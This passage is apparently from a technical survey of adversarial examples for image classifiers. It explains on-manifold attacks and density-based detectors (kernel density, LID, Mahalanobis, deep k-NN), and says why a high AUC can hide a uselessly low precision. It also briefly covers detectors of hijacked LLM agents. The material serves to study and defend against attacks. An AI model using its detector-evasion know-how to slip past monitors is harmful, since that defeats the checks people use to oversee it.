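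Lowering the error rate increases the distance only slowly. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could estimate a network's error rate, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate.

### Changing an image's latent code

Stutz and colleagues then looked for on-manifold adversarial images. For FONTS, they could use the program that generates the letters. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), they had to approximate the manifold by training a separate generative model for each class. In each model, an encoder compresses an image to ten numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image.

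Given an image with label $y$ and code $z$, their search looks for a change ζ to the code that makes the classifier $f$ as wrong as possible about the decoded image:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss. The search does not separately limit how much the pixels change, but every candidate comes from a decoder trained only on class $y$, which is meant to prevent, for example, a 5 from turning into a real 6.

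This precaution follows from their definition. An on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ has to satisfy

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

where $p$ is the true data distribution. In words, the classifier gives the wrong label while the original label is still the most probable one.

The search succeeded on all four datasets, but Stutz and colleagues found these examples "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary ones. The changes looked meaningful rather than like noise. For example, an 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. The changes were also usually larger in pixel space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of such searches to the low dimension of the learned surface and to errors in reconstructing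 images. An attacker has far fewer directions to try with ten latent numbers than with 784 pixels.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors, mistakes on inputs that the data distribution could have produced. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell, while the success rate of attacks not restricted to the manifold hardly changed. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on clean test images, especially on the FONTS dataset when training data were scarce.

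I'd qualify "ordinary", though.

The classifier made no errors on 20 million random points from the spheres, but a deliberate search found errors, also on the spheres, near most points. A test set measures the share of the manifold that a classifier gets wrong, and that share can be tiny even when almost every input has an error close to it.

### Approximate surfaces and changing labels

The spheres provide an exact manifold but are a poor model of images. They extend equally in all directions, whereas a few directions account for much of the variation among MNIST digits. Gilmer and colleagues used this difference to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. For a real network with 0.7% error, the average distance was only 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with 1.4% error, it was an estimated 5.0. On MNIST,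 a small error rate doesn't force errors to be close to most images, and the distance depends heavily on how the network is trained.

The distance of 0.18 is also less striking given that the spheres are 0.3 apart. Even if the boundary ran exactly halfway between them, an attacker who left the inner sphere would need to move only 0.15 to cross it.

In the image experiments, by contrast, the decoder's outputs only approximate the manifold. Stutz and colleagues concede that one of the letters they show, an irregular "A", is not strictly on the true manifold, and most of their altered CelebA faces are not very realistic. Some of these images may have fooled the classifier because they were off the manifold. The FONTS results avoid this problem, but they cover only synthetic letters.

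Altering an image along the manifold can also change its true label. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the class-specific models with a single model for all classes, some altered digits crossed into another class, even though they limited the change to the code more tightly. Training on such images slightly reduced accuracy.

Limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its true label either. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered MNIST digits by at most 0.3 per pixel to try to change what people saw. In a study with 40 participants, this worked for 21% of the images. It worked for 55% when they limited the number of changed pixels instead. Counting every changed prediction as a classifier error would therefore overstate how many on-manifold adversarial examples exist.

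### Evidence from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, produce far more realistic pictures than the generative models of 2018. Researchers now use them to alter existing images and to generate misclassified ones from scratch. Images generated from scratch have no clean original, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they are relevant to whether a natural-looking input can fool a network. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes such inputs as remaining on the manifold of benign data, a common assumption for which the evidence is mixed.

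In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people whether images looked modified. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and none of the six was imperceptible. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, also consistently flagged the images from four of the six. An image that looks edited is probably not a typical photograph, although people might also be suspicious of a genuine but unusual one.

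Earlier diffusion methods also don't guarantee that a picture still shows the intended class, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*. Steering a model towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong also steers it towards rare and ambiguous ones. Yu and Zou's team adds a score for how well the picture matches the class name. A ResNet50 misclassified 71.5% of the pictures this method generated for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier methods. Without a human check of the labels, we can't distinguish classifier errors from pictures that no longer show the intended class.

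*NatADiff* (2025) plotted the features of generated images alongside those of clean ImageNet photographs for 12 pairs of classes. The generated images clustered between the true class and the attack's target class. The paper likens them to natural test errors, in which a classifier relies on misleading context. This fits the view of Stutz and colleagues, but a position between two classes in a plot doesn't establish that an image lies on the manifold.

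The link with generalization has better support. Yu and colleagues report that adding generated images with reliable labels to the training data improved accuracy. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for a classifier that recognizes AI-generated images. Training it on examples made by changing a diffusion model's starting noise improved its performance on unfamiliar data much more than training on pixel-space attacks did.

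### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer to the target. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because they drift off the manifold, where the boundaries of different networks differ. They modified existing attacks to suppress this drift and to start from a learned initial change. Across 12 target networks, the average success rate rose from 22.5% to 39.3%.

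It is unclear how much of this gain comes from staying near the manifold. With PGD, the average success rate was 15.2% without either modification, 20.2% with drift suppression alone, 20.0% with the learned start alone and 28.6% with both. By default, the attack suppresses drift by resizing the image, which removes fine detail and requires no model of the manifold. Using some diffusion models instead raised the success rate by another four to five percentage points, as expected if staying near the manifold helps. But the attack uses the resizing or diffusion step only while computing the change to the image, so the finished image need not lie on the manifold. The main experiments also measure transfer rather than distance from the manifold.

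If the explanation is right, attackers who need their examples to transfer would have a reason to stay close to the manifold, even if they did not know a detector was in use. This would make detectors based on distance from the manifold less effective against them.

### What a perfect manifold test would miss

On the spheres, a detector could measure each input's distance from the centre and reject any input whose distance is not 1 or 1.3. This would be a perfect test of manifold membership, but it would accept every adversarial example that Gilmer and colleagues found with their restricted search.

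Even knowing the exact density of the data wouldn't help detect these adversarial examples. The data cover each sphere evenly, so the density at an adversarial point is the same as at any other point on that sphere. The errors have a low total probability because they occupy little of the surface, but a density score for a single input doesn't measure how much of the surface the errors occupy.

Gilmer and colleagues go further and see "no hope" of finding a characteristic that shows an adversarial example on the spheres has been tampered with. The same isoperimetric argument implies that most of a reasonably accurate classifier's errors lie close to a correctly classified point, whether or not an attacker was involved. This doesn't rule out a detector that recognizes errors in general. But with only two classes, a detector that caught every error and nothing else would make a perfect classifier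 possible, because reversing the rejected answers would correct them all.

Defences for real images have run into the same difficulty. Defense-GAN used a generative model to remove adversarial changes from an image. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a later attack broke it by searching among the images a generative model can produce.

A manifold test could still make attacks more difficult, since on-manifold examples are harder to find and usually need larger changes. But nobody has an exact test for photographs. Stutz and colleagues note that their distance measurements can't be used for detection because they require the clean original, which a detector doesn't have. Practical detectors therefore have to estimate how typical an input is from the input alone. Most do this in a network's feature space, where an image on the manifold can still look unusual.

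## How does a kernel density detector work, and what did its first tests show?

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues published one of the first detectors to rely on the manifold assumption. In effect, it tests whether an input is typical of the class the model assigns to it, so an input can pass wherever it lies in pixel space.

### From an image to a score

The detector needs a trained classifier and its training images. It first runs every training image through the classifier and stores the activations of the last hidden layer, written $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. In the code released with the paper *detecting adversarial samples*, $\phi(x)$ contains 128 numbers for MNIST and 512 for CIFAR-10.

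When a new input arrives, the network predicts a label $t$, and the detector keeps only the stored features of training images with that label, about 6,000 of them for an MNIST digit. It measures the distance from the input's features to each one. A Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function, then turns each distance into a number that is 1 at distance zero and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The density score, or kernel density estimate, is the average of these numbers:

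$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images with label $t$, and σ is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A training image contributes 0.37 at one bandwidth away, 0.02 at two, and 0.0001 at three.

Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, their version gives the highest scores to inputs far from the training data, so a rule that rejects low scores would reject the most typical inputs first. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, keep the minus sign but measure distances between logits instead of hidden activations, which makes theirs a different detector. The MNIST network computes ten logits from 128 activations, so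 at least 118 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Moving along one of these directions can lower the density in feature space without changing the density in logit space.

The last step is to reject any input whose density is below a threshold. Densities in hundreds of dimensions can be extremely small, so the detector makes this comparison using the negative logarithm of the density, which is high when the density is low. A defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. For a false positive rate of 5%, it should be the density that 95% of held-out clean images exceed.

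### An example with three training points

Suppose each image has two features, the predicted class has three training images with features (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the bandwidth is 1. A clean image at the edge of the class has features (1.2, 0.2). Its squared distances to the training points are 1.48, 0.08 and 2.08, which the kernel turns into 0.228, 0.923 and 0.125. The average is 0.43.

An adversarial example with features (2,2) is far from all three training points and scores 0.005. With any threshold between 0.005 and 0.43, the detector flags it and accepts the clean image.

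Now suppose an attack moves the features to (0.3, 0.3), in the middle of the class. This adversarial example scores 0.65, well above the clean image. A threshold high enough to reject it would also reject all three training images, since the highest-scoring of them, (0,0), reaches only 0.58. The detector uses only the position of the features, so it cannot distinguish an altered image at (0.3, 0.3) from a clean one at the same point.

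### Choosing the bandwidth

Changing the bandwidth can reorder the three scores:

| Features | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), adversarial | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.942 |
| (1.2, 0.2), clean | 0.045 | 0.43 | 0.988 |
| (0.3, 0.3), adversarial | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.996 |

At σ = 0.2 the density consists of three narrow spikes with gaps between them. The adversarial example at (0.3, 0.3) falls into a gap and now scores lower than the clean image, as it should, but clean images can fall into the gaps too. A clean image at (0.5, 0), halfway between two training points, would score 0.001, even lower than the adversarial example. With a bandwidth this small, the score depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest training point.

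At σ = 10 all three scores are close to 1. Their order is the same as at σ = 1, so a threshold could still separate the far point from the clean one, but the density no longer follows the shape of the class. When σ is much larger than the distances, the kernel is approximately $1 - d^2/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the distance, so its average depends only on how far the input is from the class mean. If some people write 7 with a crossbar and others without, and the two styles form separate clusters in feature space, the empty region halfway between the clusters would get the highest density.

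Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely. This works only if no point counts towards its own density. Otherwise, shrinking the bandwidth further can always raise the likelihood by putting a taller, narrower spike on each training point. The usual remedy is to leave out one point at a time and estimate its density from the others. *Learning, Visualizing, and Exploiting a Model for the Intrinsic Value* (2016), a study of batted baseballs, found this too slow for its dataset and held out larger groups of points instead. Simpler rules exist, but *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) notes that a common one, the normal reference rule, tends to smooth too much.

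*Detecting Adversarial Samples* used cross-validation to choose bandwidths of 1.20 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. The code includes a warning to retune the bandwidth if the network changes. None of these methods uses adversarial examples, so the bandwidth that best fits clean data may not be the best for separating it from attacks.

### The scale of the features

The density score also depends on the scale of each hidden unit, which can change without affecting the classifier's predictions. Suppose we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 in a ReLU network and divide its outgoing weights by 5. The logits stay the same for every input, but the feature space becomes five times as wide in that unit's direction.

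If this happens to the first feature in the example, the clean image moves to (6, 0.2), the second adversarial example moves to (1.5, 0.3), and the training points move to (0,0), (5,0) and (0,1). With the bandwidth still at 1, the clean image scores 0.12 and the adversarial one 0.05, so their order reverses. Retuning the bandwidth can't undo this in general, because a single bandwidth applies equally in all directions.

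Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, objects that hidden activations depend on how a network is parameterized as well as on the function it computes. The paper proposes instead a matrix that describes how the network behaves immediately around an input and that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled without altering the function. The objection is valid in principle, but the matrix was less useful for detection when Armenta compared the two representations on CIFAR-10, using 16 attacks and six detectors, one of them based on kernel density. Activations from the last hidden layer gave better results with five of the six detectors and against all 16 attacks.

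### Where an adversarial example might land

Feinman and colleagues distinguished three situations, assuming in each that the adversarial example lies off the data manifold. They called the part of the manifold that belongs to a single class a submanifold.

An adversarial example may have crossed the decision boundary but still be far from the submanifold of the class the network now predicts. Its density under that class is then low, which is the case the density score is meant to detect. The point at (2,2) illustrates this case.

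Alternatively, the example may be close to both the predicted class's submanifold and the decision boundary, with the true class's submanifold nearby on the other side. They expected density to be unreliable here, because the example is near many training examples from the predicted class. For such cases they added a second score, dropout uncertainty, which measures how much the network's output varies when random units are switched off.

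The example may also be close to the predicted class's submanifold but far from the boundary. The paper's drawing shows it in a pocket of that submanifold, an idea borrowed from Szegedy and colleagues. The example looks typical because its density is high, and the network's answer may also be stable because the boundary is far away. The paper calls this a significant difficulty for detection.

Whether a point lies in a pocket depends on the bandwidth, σ. In the three-point example, (0.3, 0.3) lies in a gap at σ = 0.2 but in the densest part of the class at σ = 1. None of the three situations covers adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, such as the errors Gilmer and colleagues later found on the concentric spheres.

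### The 2017 tests

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers). The networks classified 98.7% of clean test images correctly on MNIST, 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on SVHN. Feinman and colleagues attacked only the correctly classified images, since an attacker has no reason to alter an image that the network already misclassifies.

The first tests used FGSM, JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps and usually ends well past the decision boundary. The tests used the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, so they did not measure how the detector handles the L2 version described earlier.

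On MNIST, the attacks' average L2 distortion ranged from 2.62 for BIM-A to 6.22 for FGSM. These averages are all well above 1.3, the average distance to an error that Gilmer and colleagues later found for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion was only 0.48 for BIM-A, compared with 2.14 for BIM-B.

For each set of adversarial images, the tests included an equal number of noisy ones. For FGSM and BIM, the noise was Gaussian, with the same average L2 length as the attack's perturbations. For JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the noise randomly flipped as many pixels as the attack changed. The detector was supposed to accept these noisy images along with the clean ones. This was a sensible control because random noise also moves images off the manifold, so a detector that reacted to every disturbance would have done badly.

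A logistic regression, which here takes a weighted sum of two scores and turns it into a probability, combined density with dropout uncertainty. The table gives the AUC of this combined detector in per cent:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner (L0) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 85.5 |
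| SVHN | 89.0 | 82.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

The detector's weakest result was on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, the simplest attack in the set. Its AUC there was 72.2%, which means it would rank a harmless image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in more than a quarter of random pairs.

The two versions of BIM differ mainly in how far they continue past the boundary. Going further made the attack harder to detect on MNIST, where the AUC fell from 97.2% to 82.1%, but easier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. So even when attackers ignored the detector, its performance on one dataset did not reliably predict its performance on another.

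It is hard to say how much of this performance came from density, because the paper lists AUC figures only for the combination of density and uncertainty. It also plots separate curves for the two, and the combination does better than either.

### What the tests left open

The density score requires only clean training images, so it fits Feinman and colleagues' description of their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". The combined detector doesn't fit that description, because they fitted its logistic regression after attacking every correctly classified training image with the same four methods that they later used in the test. The weights could therefore adapt to how these particular attacks affect density and uncertainty.

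A detector that weighs only two scores has limited room to memorize an attack. But the best balance between the scores may differ between attacks, and testing on an attack left out of the training would have shown how much this matters. Other detectors have failed such tests. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a separate detector network that was trained on FGSM examples and then could not detect JSMA examples. It also struggled with FGSM examples that were less distorted than those in its training.

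The released code, *detecting adversarial samples*, doesn't follow the paper's procedure. Its script fits the logistic regression to scores from the test images and then calculates the AUC on the same images. This probably inflates the AUC only slightly, because the regression fits very few weights to thousands of images. The script also handles one attack at a time, so it can't reproduce the figures for all attacks together, and it doesn't test the detector on unfamiliar attacks.

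Training the combined detector on the classifier's own training images creates another risk. Each clean training image is one of the points that define the density, so it adds a kernel value of 1 to its own score unless the calculation leaves it out. In the three-point example, (1,0) scores 0.50 if it is included and 0.25 if it isn't. New clean images don't get this increase, so a detector fitted without correcting for it would learn to associate clean images with densities that are too high.

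The choice of harmless images also affects the results. The released script drops every test image that the network misclassifies, about one in six on CIFAR-10. Some of the dropped images probably have unusual features for the label the network gives them, so a detector in use would likely produce more false positives than the test suggests. But half of the harmless images in the test contained artificial noise, which may have made the task harder than with clean images alone. The AUC against an even mixture is the average of the AUCs against its two halves, so a reported 90% could mean 95% against clean images and 85% against noisy ones, or the reverse.

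Finally, every attack in these tests targeted only the classifier. The results apply to unaware attackers and say nothing about informed ones.

### Why a high AUC can still mean useless alarms

Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 90 of them. It also rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

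The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If the detector caught every adversarial input, its precision in this example would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of its alarms to be right at the original true positive rate, it could reject at most about one in 11,000 clean inputs.

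Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Erbacher reports that machine-learning detectors in that field still mostly had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and rarely 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, only about 8% of the alarms in the example would be correct.

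The AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. It also doesn't determine the true positive rate at a given false positive rate. The detector imagined earlier, with an AUC of 90% and a blind spot for a fifth of adversarial inputs, catches the other 80% with no false positives. Another detector could have the same AUC but rank a tenth of clean inputs above every adversarial input and the rest below them all. It would catch nothing until it had rejected 10% of clean inputs. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) criticizes the AUC for this reason, because it gives equal weight to all thresholds, although most are far from any that a defender would use.

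The detector in the example, which has a 90% true positive rate at 1% false positives, is also probably much better than the ones tested in 2017. If the scores for harmless and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be 99.5%. Under the same assumption, the MNIST result, an AUC of 92.6%, corresponds to a true positive rate of only about 39% at 1% false positives, and the CIFAR-10 result, an AUC of 85.5%, to about 20%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are only illustrative.

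*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the same effect in a different kind of detector, which examines the records of AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One such detector had an AUC of 87.9%, but when 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only one session in 10,000 contained an attack, the same error rates would produce roughly 2,500 false alerts for every true one. With attacks still in 2% of sessions, changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, which is another reason to check what a test counts as harmless.

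Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that every detection paper report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to report precision and to calculate the AUC only over false positive rates a defender could tolerate.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to investigate each one, 111 false alarms for every real attack would make the detector close to useless. If the system just asks the user to take another photograph, the main drawback is that 1% of honest users have to try again, and this hardly changes with the number of attackers.

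## What other measures of density and distance have been tried?

A kernel density score depends on a bandwidth and treats all directions in feature space alike. In 2018 three research groups proposed scores that avoid one or both of these problems. Other researchers returned to pixel space and estimated density there with generative models. All the results in this section are for attackers unaware of the detector.

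### How quickly neighbours accumulate

If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate around a point indicates the dimension of the data there. This rate is the local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, turned into a detector. They estimate it from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

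$$\text{estimated LID of } x = \frac{k}{\ln\dfrac{r_k}{r_1} + \ln\dfrac{r_k}{r_2} + \dots + \ln\dfrac{r_k}{r_k}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. If all the neighbours are about equally far away, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to zero, and the estimate is large.

Suppose a point lies on a line and its four nearest neighbours, also on the line, are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimated dimension is 1.7. The true value is 1, but the formula overestimates it with so few neighbours. If the point moves 3 units off the line at a right angle, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. It rises because the move adds the same amount to every squared distance, which makes the distances more alike.

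Ma and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial examples should score higher than clean inputs. An attack can usually change every pixel, so it can move an image in far more directions than the manifold has. The altered image's neighbours also probably come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. Neither reason applies to adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. On the concentric spheres, for instance, the data have the same dimension around an adversarial point as around any other.

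Two points can have the same density but different LID. In one of the paper's illustrations, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial point.

To score an input, the detector draws a random batch of 100 clean training images and finds the input's nearest neighbours among them, 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. It repeats this at every layer of the network, which for the CIFAR-10 network gives 26 estimates. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images then combines them. The table shows the AUC on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

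| Score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 64.9 | 68.4 | 98.7 | 85.8 | 91.4 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 70.5 | 81.6 | 97.3 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Density and uncertainty | 70.4 | 81.3 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| LID | 82.4 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 |

The table also lists AUCs for density and uncertainty separately, whereas Feinman and colleagues listed them only for the two combined. On CIFAR-10, density alone did little better than chance against FGSM and BIM-A, and combining it with uncertainty never raised the AUC more than about two points above the better of the two measures alone. LID had the highest AUC against every attack, but it beat uncertainty by less than one point on BIM-A, so the paper's claim of "large margins" on all attacks is too strong.

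### What the LID score responds to

Ma and colleagues' argument is about images that leave the data manifold, but their score seems to depend mainly on what the network does with a change rather than on how far the change takes the image from the manifold in pixel space. In the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the output, most clearly at the softmax layer. One might expect to see the difference at the input layer if leaving the manifold produced it. Noisy images also scored almost exactly like clean ones at the softmax layer, although random noise leaves the manifold too.

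The batch size suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so about ten of a clean image's 20 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. At the softmax layer, a confidently classified clean image has ten neighbours very close to it and ten far away, which gives a low estimate. An adversarial example on the decision boundary, with its probability split between two classes, is about equally far from the 20 or so images in those classes, which gives a high estimate.

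This could explain much of the success against the Carlini-Wagner attack, since Ma and colleagues tested its low-confidence version. But it can't explain the result on BIM-B, which usually continues well past the boundary.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in two ways that the original study had not. They varied the confidence of the adversarial examples, and they used examples computed on a different network, which LID was ineffective at characterizing. They concluded from both tests that LID has only a limited ability to characterize adversarial examples.

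### Distance in units of spread

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, kept the idea of density in feature space but replaced the thousands of small kernels with one bell-shaped distribution per class. They average the features $\phi(x)$ of the training images in each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. Then they subtract each image's class mean from its features and calculate a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains, pooled over all classes. This matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score is

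$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary in the same direction. The score is the negative of this distance to the closest class, so a low score is suspicious.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. A shift of 2 along the first gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, and a shift of 0.5 along the second gives 0.5²/0.01 = 25. The first shift is four times as long in Euclidean distance, but clean images often vary by 2 along the first feature and almost never by 0.5 along the second. The fitted Gaussian's density falls to 61% of its peak after the first shift and to about four millionths of its peak after the second.

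This also solves the scaling problem, which a single bandwidth can't. If one feature becomes five times as large, its squared shift and its variance both grow 25-fold, so the distance stays the same.

However, a single bell shape can't represent a class with separate clusters. If there are two, its density is highest in the empty region between them, as happens with a kernel density estimate whose bandwidth is too large.

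Lee and colleagues justify the bell shape by a link with the softmax function. If each class's features followed a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities given the features would have the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. Other distributions also lead to this form, so the link motivates the assumption but doesn't prove it. Better support comes from their finding that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own answer.

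The classes share a covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples per class to fit separate ones, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, has 500 training images per class. If the network has 512 features, a covariance matrix estimated from 500 images can't be inverted.

Unlike kernel density, the detector also ignores the predicted label and checks only whether an input is typical of any class. If an attack moves an image of a 5 just over the decision boundary but leaves its features close to those of ordinary 5s, the distance in that layer can remain small even though the network now classifies the image as a 3.

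### Combining layers

Measuring the distance at several layers gives more chances to detect an adversarial image. Lee and colleagues compute a score at the end of each block of layers, after averaging each channel over the image to reduce the number of features. Before each measurement, they also change the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which they found can separate abnormal inputs more clearly from normal ones. They then use logistic regression to weight and combine the scores.

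Scores from earlier layers were often better than those from the final features, including against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. This may be because early layers retain more detail about the particular image.

The next table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer ResNet. In the first three rows, the logistic regression was trained on the same attack it was tested on. In the last three, it was trained only on FGSM. The density detector here combines kernel density with the network's confidence instead of dropout uncertainty.

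| Detector | Trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | same attack | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 |
| LID | same attack | 99.7 | 96.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis | same attack | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| Density and confidence | FGSM | 83.5 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| LID | FGSM | 99.7 | 95.4 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |

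Mahalanobis also did best in nearly all of the other comparisons, which covered CIFAR-100, SVHN and a second type of network. In one of the exceptions, detectors for the ResNet on SVHN were trained only on FGSM and tested on DeepFool, where density and confidence reached 84.3% and Mahalanobis reached 72.2%.

The paper's introduction says that the share of Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples caught rose from 82.9% to 95.8% when the detector accepts 95% of clean images. The results section gives almost the same pair, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUCs. The figures are probably AUCs, since that matches the full table, which makes the claim weaker than the introduction suggests.

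The absolute figures don't carry over well between studies. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, LID reached 98.9% in Ma and colleagues' tests and 82.2% in Lee and colleagues'. The two teams used different networks and may have used different attack settings. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on camera sensors, notes that both LID and Mahalanobis detectors often get worse on deeper networks and more complex data. The difference between the two LID figures is consistent with this, but doesn't establish whether depth was the cause.

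### Do the neighbours agree with the answer?

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) scores an input by the labels of its neighbours, which LID and Mahalanobis distance both discard. At each layer, the method finds the training images whose activations are closest to the input's and looks up their labels. An altered 5 may still resemble other 5s in the early layers even if the last layer places it among the 3s, so the neighbours' labels will differ between layers.

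For each candidate label $j$, the method counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \ell \text{ with a label other than } j\}$$

It then compares this count with the counts for held-out clean images with their correct labels. The label's credibility is the share of these images with at least as much disagreement. The method, a form of conformal prediction, outputs the most credible label and can reject the input if that label's credibility is low.

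Suppose the network has three layers, and we look at five neighbours in each. Of the altered 5's neighbours, one is a 3 and four are 5s in the first layer, two are 3s and three are 5s in the second, and all five are 3s in the last. The label 3 has 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 disagreements and the label 5 has 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, so the answer is still 3. But if only two of 100 held-out clean images have seven or more disagreements, the credibility of that answer is 2%.

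This score needs no bandwidth, covariance matrix or adversarial training examples, although the defender has to choose the number of neighbours. It also tests directly whether an input is typical of a class. However, it ignores how far away the nearest neighbours are, so the answer for an input far from all the training data still gets full credibility if those neighbours share a label.

### Dividing one density by another

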